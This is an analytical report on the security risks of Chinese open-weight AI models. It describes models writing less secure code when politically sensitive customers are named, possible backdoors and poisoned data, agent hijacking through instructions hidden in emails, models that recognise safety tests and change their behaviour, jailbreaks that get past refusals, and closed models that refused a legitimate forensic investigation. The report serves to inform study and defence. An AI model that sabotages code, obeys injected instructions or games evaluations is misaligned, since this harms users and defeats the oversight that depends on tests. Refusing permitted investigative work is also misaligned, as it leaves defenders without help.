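The closest thing to a documented backdoor comes from tests that the American security firm CrowdStrike published in November 2025. They suggested that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for customers the Chinese government dislikes.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of a system prompt. Every version began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and some added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers sent each combination of task and prompt five times, making 30,250 requests per model. They used R1's raw weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. A second language model scored the security of each answer. A person checked 85 of its verdicts on vulnerable code and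 found 91 per cent of them accurate.

When the prompt had no added phrase, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports a rate of 16 per cent for one Western open model. Adding that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet raised R1's rate to 27.2 per cent. This is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43 per cent, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 per cent.

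Some of the individual failures were serious. CrowdStrike asked R1 for code to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. R1 wrote passwords and keys directly into the code, which did not run, and described the code as following PayPal's best practices. For a Uyghur community website, R1 built a working sign-up page and an administrator's panel but did not include a check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. CrowdStrike repeated this request several times and found severe flaws every time. A football fan club website, used as a control, also had flaws, but they were much milder.

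Uren suspected CrowdStrike of picking out its worst results, because it published an exact rate for only one politically sensitive prompt. The numbers give this suspicion some support. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers. If R1's true rate were always 19 per cent, a rise of eight points would occur by chance in about one in a hundred comparisons, so one such rise among 120 altered prompts would be unremarkable. But CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Chance is unlikely to explain why the effects appeared for exactly those subjects, so the effect is probably real, though its usual size is unclear.

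CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the firm suggests that training R1 to do so may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, which may then have lowered the quality of its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject makes it behave badly on others. Uren finds the explanation plausible and compares R1 with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, whose answers for a time described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

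Others drew stronger conclusions. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use any available tool against American security. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, suggested that the flaws might be deliberate in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). Its main technical argument is that R1 added the vulnerabilities only after it had finished reasoning. CrowdStrike did not report this. It reported a similar pattern in R1's refusals, in which R1 would sometimes plan the requested program in detail, then end its reasoning and decline to write it. R1 refused 45 per cent of requests when the customer was Falun Gong. This shows that the weights contain a political refusal, but it is not evidence about whether anyone put flaws into the code, or who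 did.

Two later studies found similar effects in other models. The consulting firm Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. Its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 per cent when the customer was a US government agency. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20 and 5 per cent, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's code became more secure. Booz Allen saw no model insert a backdoor and says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional.

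The size of these effects is uncertain. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that the firm scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, because models often refused. An even spread over five models and 27 prompts would give fewer than eight scored answers per combination, although the firm repeated its key tests up to 15 times. The appendix also says that the Chinese models always refused tasks aimed at China while accepting identical ones aimed at Russia, but its own chart shows average refusal rates of between 2 and 80 per cent.

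In October, Hirundo ran and attacked programs written by Qwen3-Coder, a stricter test than asking another model to judge the code. Luria describes asking the model for the same web service thousands of times, changing only the customer's name. Attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. Even when told to write secure code, the model left 74 per cent of the US contractor's apps open to attack, compared with 59 per cent of those for neutral customers.

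Hirundo sells the retraining that it says fixes the problem. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen because it showed the clearest gap among 11 tasks. Nobody had replicated the result by 1 November. Even in the best case, the apps for the Chinese contractor, more than half failed. In *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, Uren (2026) concludes that anyone using Qwen's code would need other checks anyway.

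After Hirundo retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove its political bias, the three gaps it had highlighted were no longer significant, though another comparison still showed a significant gap for the US contractor. This fits CrowdStrike's explanation that the flaws are a side effect of political training, but doesn't prove it, because retraining can also weaken a deliberate backdoor.

These flaws would make a poor weapon even if DeepSeek or Alibaba planted them on purpose. R1 wrote code without serious flaws for the Tibetan control system nearly three quarters of the time, and it often wrote vulnerable code for everybody else. An attacker would have to examine each program to find out whether it had a weakness and what it was. But a state that attacks thousands of systems could still benefit from a higher average rate of flaws, whether or not anyone intended it. The intention matters less to customers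 than the code, which they can test before use.

### Three government evaluations

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated several Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST. Some benchmarks measured agent hijacking, in which an agent follows an attacker's instructions, hidden in something it reads such as an email, instead of its user's. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. DeepSeek's models also gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models did.

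Kimi K2 Thinking came next, in November 2025. CAISI published results on the model's abilities and censorship, but none on hijacking. To measure censorship, CAISI asked political questions and counted how many of the Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek because CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September.

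By July 2026 the results on hijacking looked very different. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office where the model worked with invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks and adapted them to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

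The adaptive test is a better guide to how the models would withstand a determined attacker, because Z.ai could have trained its model against the public attacks. But CAISI ran the adaptive test with only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so the ranking is tentative. CAISI also tested the American models with their developers' extra filters in place. Those filters may explain part of the American models' advantage, and a company could add its own to GLM-5.2.

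The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used known tricks for getting around refusals. It never refused when CAISI gave it ten agent tasks that involved building software exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. These results apply to the model as Z.ai released it, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

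Weakness to hijacking differs from a backdoor, which gives an advantage to whoever knows the trigger. Any criminal who can send an email can try to hijack an agent, and nobody has to plant the weakness, because models process instructions and data as the same kind of text and can confuse the two. A company may suffer more from hijacking than from a backdoor, since far more people can attempt it. But the company can measure the weakness before using a model, and the change between DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 suggests that developers can reduce it. None of the benchmarks CAISI describes for GLM-5.2 tests for hidden triggers, so a good score on them is not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

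### Does censorship pass to derivatives?

Censorship is the best-documented political behaviour in Chinese models, and it has a legal cause. Rules in force since August 2023 forbid AI services offered to the public in mainland China from producing, for example, content that incites subversion. The rules don't specifically mention published weights, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, but developers who train a model to comply and then release its weights pass the censorship on.

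Anyone with the weights can remove much of the censorship. The company Interpretic AI put 113 politically sensitive questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, and another model classified 98 of the answers as censored. After Interpretic edited the weights, the number fell to four. The company has not explained how it made the edit or said whether a person checked the classifications, and it warns that an uncensored answer can still be wrong.

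Censorship can also disappear when a company distils a Chinese model. The San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one about something else. Albergotti reports that the DeepSeek model's answer denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model's answer stated that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship did not carry over. One possible reason is that a model learns little about Xinjiang from answers about option pricing.

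Other derivatives have kept the political behaviour of the Chinese models they draw on. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* documents local adaptations of Chinese models in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that censor human rights content or promote restricted definitions of rights. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether a derivative is censored from its name or country of origin, and has to test it with political questions.

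American models also have this problem. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to want this, so a more likely cause is that much of the Chinese text available for training has already been through China's censors.

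### Models that recognise a test

All of these evaluations assume that a model behaves in the same way when nobody is testing it. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, tested that assumption in 2026 by placing models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or their continued operation. It measured how often they recognised the test and changed their behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives the scores:

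| Model | Developer | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic (US) | nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai (China) | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 17% |

An American model had the highest score. Neo Research attributes DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, because the model often noticed that a scenario was fictional but did not consistently act on it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had scored close to zero only a few months earlier. If the ability grows with general skill, it will be a problem for anyone testing a strong model.

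Evaluation awareness is not a backdoor, because nobody has to plant it and no outsider holds a trigger, but it makes good test results less informative. GLM-5.2 might have resisted some attacks in CAISI's simulated office because it recognised the office as a simulation. Bad results are less affected, since a model is unlikely to behave worse because it recognises a safety test. An attacker could also build on this ability by training a model to misbehave only when a situation seems real. Testers would then have no single trigger word or date to search for.

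### The case for caution without proof

A buyer doesn't need proof of a backdoor to avoid a model, and two buyers who accept the same evidence can make different choices. Suppose a backdoor in Kimi would cost a power company $1 billion, and using a more trusted model would cost it an extra $5 million. Switching is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than half a percentage point. For a start-up that would lose $1 million to a backdoor and saves $100,000 by using Kimi, switching is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance by more than ten points.

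China's National Intelligence Law is the main reason to think a backdoor is more likely in a Chinese model, because it requires companies to help the intelligence services even when doing so would hurt their business. The law gives Beijing less control over open weights than over a hosted service, because Beijing could order a company to change a hosted model at any time but would have to give an order about open weights before their release. A copy that someone has already downloaded will not change, although its owner may later download a new version that contains a backdoor.

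Beijing could also benefit from vulnerabilities it did not order. CNAS (2026) argues that wide use of Chinese models gives China's intelligence services more to attack "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The evidence on insecure code supports a modest version of this argument. Anyone can look for flaws in Qwen-generated code, but China's services would be particularly interested in flaws in American defence software.

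Hidden derivatives make the risk harder to manage. In a report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. A hospital that has ruled out Chinese models may therefore be using one inside software from an American supplier. Research by Cisco reached a similar conclusion, that a label naming a model's country can hide where it came from and what behaviour it inherited, according to Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*

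The committees' fifth finding is that Chinese models pose a growing risk as their abilities improve, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave and how secure they are. The experiments with planted backdoors show that ordinary tests can miss such differences. But a clean result on an ordinary test could not count against the finding, because the finding already says that such tests may miss problems. The committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

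One reply is that the same reasoning applies to any supplier whose models outsiders cannot audit. Fedasiuk, who favours action against the risks of Chinese AI, wrote in War on the Rocks that the difficulty of auditing AI software is "not about China, but about AI as a technology". Chinese officials make the same argument about American products. In July 2026 a Chinese government software vulnerability database warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CNA's *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports the allegation that the tool could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent. A Global Times editorial, *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), concluded that China could be secure only if it controlled its whole hardware and software supply chain.

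That allegation concerns an ordinary program sending data to its maker, not behaviour hidden in a model's weights. Still, the editorial's reasoning is very close to that of the House committees, with the countries swapped. The reply rebuts the claim that Chinese models are uniquely hard to trust. It doesn't show that every buyer faces the same risk from every supplier, because the risk also depends on whether the supplier's government has a reason to harm the buyer. The Pentagon has more to fear from a model made in Beijing than from one made in San Francisco, while the reverse is true for the Chinese army, and a ministry in India or Brazil may reasonably distrust both.

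Open weights give such a ministry a practical advantage over a foreign closed service. The ministry can run the model on a network with no outside connection, keep the same copy for years and scan it again as detection methods improve. It would learn more if the developer also released the training data, but an audit could still miss a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues showed that poisoned data can look harmless when tested alone.

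## What does an adversary gain when weights are published?

When a country publishes its own models, its enemies can download them, which is a different risk from relying on foreign models. How much the weights help a hostile army or a criminal depends on what they could have used instead.

Publishing a model's weights can greatly help criminals and small groups while adding very little to the abilities of a rival state with strong laboratories. Such a state can train a comparable model within months, or may already have one. Criminals and small groups usually can't train one, and the provider of a closed model can shut down their accounts.

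### The Llama case

In the best-known military case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. They fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta could not stop people who already had the weights. The researchers did not say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

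Llama probably saved Chinese laboratories a lot of work, since many built their first models on it. Chinese military researchers need American weights much less now. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS study, counts at least seven Chinese developers of powerful open-weight systems. American lawmakers have also turned their attention to Chinese developers, and the House Homeland Security Committee's November report has an annex on Z.ai and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force.

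When Amazon published Ergo's weights in December 2026, the Chinese army gained little, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was stronger and already free to download. The army would gain much more from the weights of the best closed American model. States with no leading laboratory can also download the Chinese models, so they have a substitute for most American releases.

### A formula for who gains

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* expresses this reasoning as a formula. If a developer withholds a model, other groups look for a substitute, which they might train, steal, distil, buy through a middleman or get from another developer's release. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate of *r* per year. Its average wait is then 1/*r* years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−rt).

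If the developer releases the model instead, every group has it from the start. The release therefore adds

q e^(−rt)

to a group's expected ability at time *t*, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. A group that finds substitutes quickly gains little from a release, because it would probably have had one by then anyway.

Commey compares sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, with defenders spread across many organisations. The table shows what a release adds for each group after one year if the model is equally useful to both (*q* = 1).

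| | Adversaries' rate | Added for adversaries | Defenders' rate | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Counter-case | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 0.22 |

In the baseline, adversaries wait about 13 months on average for a substitute and defenders about 17, so withholding the model holds back the people protecting hospitals and software projects more than the spies it is meant to hinder. In the counter-case, defenders find substitutes quickly and adversaries don't, so a release adds nearly four times as much for the adversaries.

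Both sets of rates are assumptions, and so is equal usefulness. Elsewhere in the paper, Commey's baseline makes the model slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, a release adds nearly the same amount for adversaries (0.43) as for defenders (0.47). The formula is better for showing what people disagree about than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

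A rival state about four months behind the leader would have a rate of 3, so a release would add 0.47 to its ability after three months but only 0.05 after a year. In practice, a laboratory's lag is more regular than the formula assumes. A rival that always took exactly four months would gain the full benefit of a release at three months and none at a year.

The formula also treats each group's search as independent, but many substitutes become available to everyone at once. When Z.ai publishes a model, a criminal in one country and a hospital in another can download it on the same day. The more substitutes come from public releases, the smaller the difference between how long adversaries and defenders wait for one.

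### How long is the wait for hacking skills?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. A few months can matter a great deal, because companies with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, and each model had five attempts at each task. AISI thought a technically minded beginner could usually solve 18 of them, while the hardest eight required at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

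The other tests used simulated company networks, in which a model must carry an attack through many stages by itself. The main one, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out.

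AISI concluded that the best open models trailed by four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months. AISI has not published the model-by-model results behind the older figure, so outsiders can't check how much the lag has shrunk.

The networks are also easier to attack than real ones, because nobody defends them and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

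The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, and a weaker model becomes more dangerous when its user can afford many failed attempts.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The joint British and American test that found Kimi K3 weak at hacking took place in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine, for an average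 of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it for none.

K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The testers concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it a way in. That success rate may be enough for a criminal with many targets, though a failed attempt on a real network could alert the victim.

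The testers had switched off the American models' extra safeguards to measure what the models could do. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security companies could use the model under controlled conditions while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, and came behind only those two at exploiting them. Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

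Commey's paper also has a formula for how much defenders gain from a delay like this. If selected defenders put protection in place at rate *m*, and adversaries find substitutes at rate *r*, the chance that a defender finishes first in a head start of *w* years is

m / (m + r) × (1 − e^(−(m + r)w))

Commey's baseline sets *m* at 2.5, so putting protection in place takes about five months on average. With *r* at 0.95, a two-week head start gives a 9 per cent chance of success, and a four-month head start gives 50 per cent. These rates are assumptions too, but two weeks is more useful for testing a model than for repairing other people's software.

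Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added programs to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove these protections.

Later tests confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large step forward. In September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model so far.

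Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and shared only with trusted defenders. According to the hosting company Donweb's blog, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

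Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but three testers with no model to sell also found a big improvement. In July AISI had warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump. If Anthropic's comparison is right, an open model matched it within the four to seven months AISI had measured for earlier models.

During those months, companies with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, and attackers can use GLM-5.3 to search for flaws that haven't been fixed.

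### The South Korean bank breaches

At the end of September 2026, someone began using AI agents to break into South Korean financial companies. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) described the breaches as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reported that regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records by mid-October. Shinhan Bank had about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank had 119 and Hana Bank had 89.

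CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker probably spoke Chinese and wanted money. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automatically tests networks for weaknesses, and ran it mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. In separate sessions of Claude Code, the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and an American model, Grok 4.6.

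If one person did this, it is the kind of case that most worries critics of open weights. Police had not established whether they were looking for an individual or a group. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI now lets people hack easily "even without specialized skills", but the evidence for his claim is thin. In one session the attacker asked for help with the CV of a 26-year-old security researcher, after giving a birth date that would have made the person 19. The attacker had some training if the CV was genuine, but if it was false, the attacker's skills are unknown.

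It is also unclear how much published weights helped the attacker. CrowdStrike identified the models, but Lee's account does not establish whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's model privately or paid for it as a service, which would have been possible even if DeepSeek had not published the weights. The banks' defences were also poor. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, so a competent hacker might have broken into some of them without AI.

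The breaches weaken one argument against banning open models. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Donweb reports that he thought this undermined calls for a ban. CrowdStrike published its findings the next day. Lambert's point still partly holds, because GLM-5.3 was not the attacker's main model, but a month without a known attack was not strong evidence of safety.

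Attacks with privately run models are also harder to notice. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that such models could help criminals at many stages of their work, with one person supervising a team of hacking agents. Anthropic has described criminals and spies working this way with Claude, which it knew because they were using its service. No provider can monitor a model on a criminal's own machine, so investigators depend on whatever traces the attacker leaves.

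### When the defender needs the weights

The strongest example on the other side is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions and wanted AI agents to work out what the intruders had done and which passwords and keys they had reached. Closed models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack, so Hugging Face completed the work with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

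Hugging Face also kept sensitive evidence about its systems away from outside companies by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model was a sensible choice because the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep had found it as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company less able to defend itself against American models. That is right about this incident, although Hugging Face might have managed, more slowly, without GLM-5.2. But one incident can't show how often closed models fail defenders, and nobody has given the same evidence to several open and closed models and compared the results.

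Commey points out that defenders could get some of the same help without a public release. A developer could give hospitals or power companies a private copy for emergencies, or let identified investigators use a closed model with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a tested model ready on one's own machines. Such arrangements would help organisations that prepare in advance and that a developer trusts, but they might leave out a volunteer who maintains free software.

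Z.ai argues for release on behalf of such people. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But scanning doesn't require published weights either, because Z.ai can do it on its own servers. The main benefit of downloading the weights is that defenders can work on code and evidence they would never send to Z.ai.

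### What the waiting times leave out

The comparison between adversaries and defenders omits small attackers, who matter most when states already have their own models. A petty criminal with no other way to get a capable model has a rate close to zero, so e^(−rt) stays close to 1 and a release adds the model's full usefulness, even years later. Commey treats these people separately. If a rival state has a substitute already, releasing a model with safeguards is better than restricting it when

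b + h − m > ρI

Here *h* is the harm that defenders prevent each year with the released model, *b* is its other yearly benefits, such as privacy and lower prices, and *m* is the harm done each year by small attackers. *I* is a one-off penalty for being unable to take the model back, and ρ is a discount rate that converts *I* into a yearly amount. Commey sets ρ at 0.35, so if *I* were 100, release would require a net benefit of more than 35 a year. The rival state's gain drops out of the calculation.

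Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions to see which policy came out best. Restricting access was best in 2.5 per cent of cases where small attackers did least harm and 38.2 per cent of cases where they did most. The result therefore depends heavily on how much harm small attackers do, which nobody has measured. The percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the range of assumptions.

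Trained refusals could reduce the harm from small attackers, even though experts can remove them, because someone with little skill may give up when a model refuses. That protection looks weak in GLM-5.3's case, given how often simple tricks worked. The House committee says that removing an open model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Only one person has to pay for this, because they can upload the altered copy for everyone else.

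The irreversible harm is harder to quantify. Some of the danger fades as defenders repair the flaws that an old model can find. But a published model can become more dangerous after its release, when someone fine-tunes it for crime or builds better software for running it as an agent. ARTEX, one example of such software, turned a general-purpose DeepSeek model into a tool for breaking into banks. Before release, a developer can't test a model with tools that nobody has built yet.

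The computing power needed to run the largest models limits what small groups gain from published weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3, which a state can easily afford but a small gang usually can't. The gang would have to rent chips or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company could watch for abuse and close the account, much as a closed developer does, but the gang could choose the least careful host.

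It also weakens with time. General ability has reached models small enough for a home computer within about a year. If hacking skills do so as quickly, a small attacker could run a model comparable to GLM-5.3 at home, unobserved, by the end of 2027.

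## What can governments do, and which problem does each measure address?

Governments can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. They can decide which models their own agencies use, tell buyers where a model came from, help or stop domestic developers who want to publish weights, and make it harder for rivals to train the next model. Most of these measures deal with only one of the dangers of open weights. For example, removing a Chinese model from a ministry protects the ministry from any backdoor in it, but a criminal can still download the same model.

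By late July 2026, senior US officials had threatened to punish Chinese AI companies, and some were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft and more than 200 other organisations then signed an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". In a reply published a few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban but called for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests. In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on their investigation into Chinese models, with 12 recommendations.

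Most of these parties would gain from the policies they support. Among the letter's signatories, Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that open models run on, Fireworks earns money by hosting other companies' models, and DoorDash was under investigation by the House committees for using Chinese models. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models, and all three of Amodei's measures would slow competitors that undercut its prices. Axios cited a source close to the administration who claimed that leading laboratories or their allies lobby every few months for a ban on open-weight models, and Uren repeats the claim. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban. Moolenaar chairs a committee that Congress set up to scrutinise the Chinese Communist Party.

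### Keeping foreign models out of government and business

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using technology from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reported that the order also covers products and services that other suppliers developed using DeepSeek. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would keep AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of federal agencies, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

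Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House chairmen want to extend restrictions beyond the agencies themselves, barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

These restrictions protect against backdoors more than any other measure, because a backdoor can't act in a system that doesn't run the model. They also apply to the buyers with the most to lose. Unlike many start-ups, a power company can justify paying extra to avoid a small chance of sabotage.

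Government bans on DeepSeek are hard to enforce. An agency can quickly remove DeepSeek's app, but it will find a DeepSeek model inside a supplier's product only if the supplier knows about it and says so. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a CNAS analyst, also points out that code written for a start-up may later belong to a defence contractor.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms companies. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is a fair warning about delay, but replacing AI models would probably cost less. The House Homeland Security Committee itself says that replacing a model's derivatives can take months, but the work doesn't involve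 replacing physical equipment.

A ban on business use would probably rest on the Commerce Department's powers over information and communications technology from foreign adversaries. The CNAS analyst describes two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a category of technology for internet-connected cars from all suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The department could target Moonshot as it did Kaspersky, or ban every Chinese model from certain uses, as it did with the car technology.

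The antivirus and connected-car precedents don't fit downloaded weights very well. Antivirus software has privileged access to a computer and takes constant updates from its maker, and a connected car communicates with outside systems. A copy of Kimi on an American server does none of these things. The precedents fit DeepSeek's app and programming interface much better, since these send users' data to a company under Chinese law.

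A ban would also do nothing about adversary access. As Amodei says, the people who might use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That is a good argument, but his reply covers only the dangers he considers most serious. It leaves out the danger a ban would reduce, which is that a Chinese model might harm the American company that runs it.

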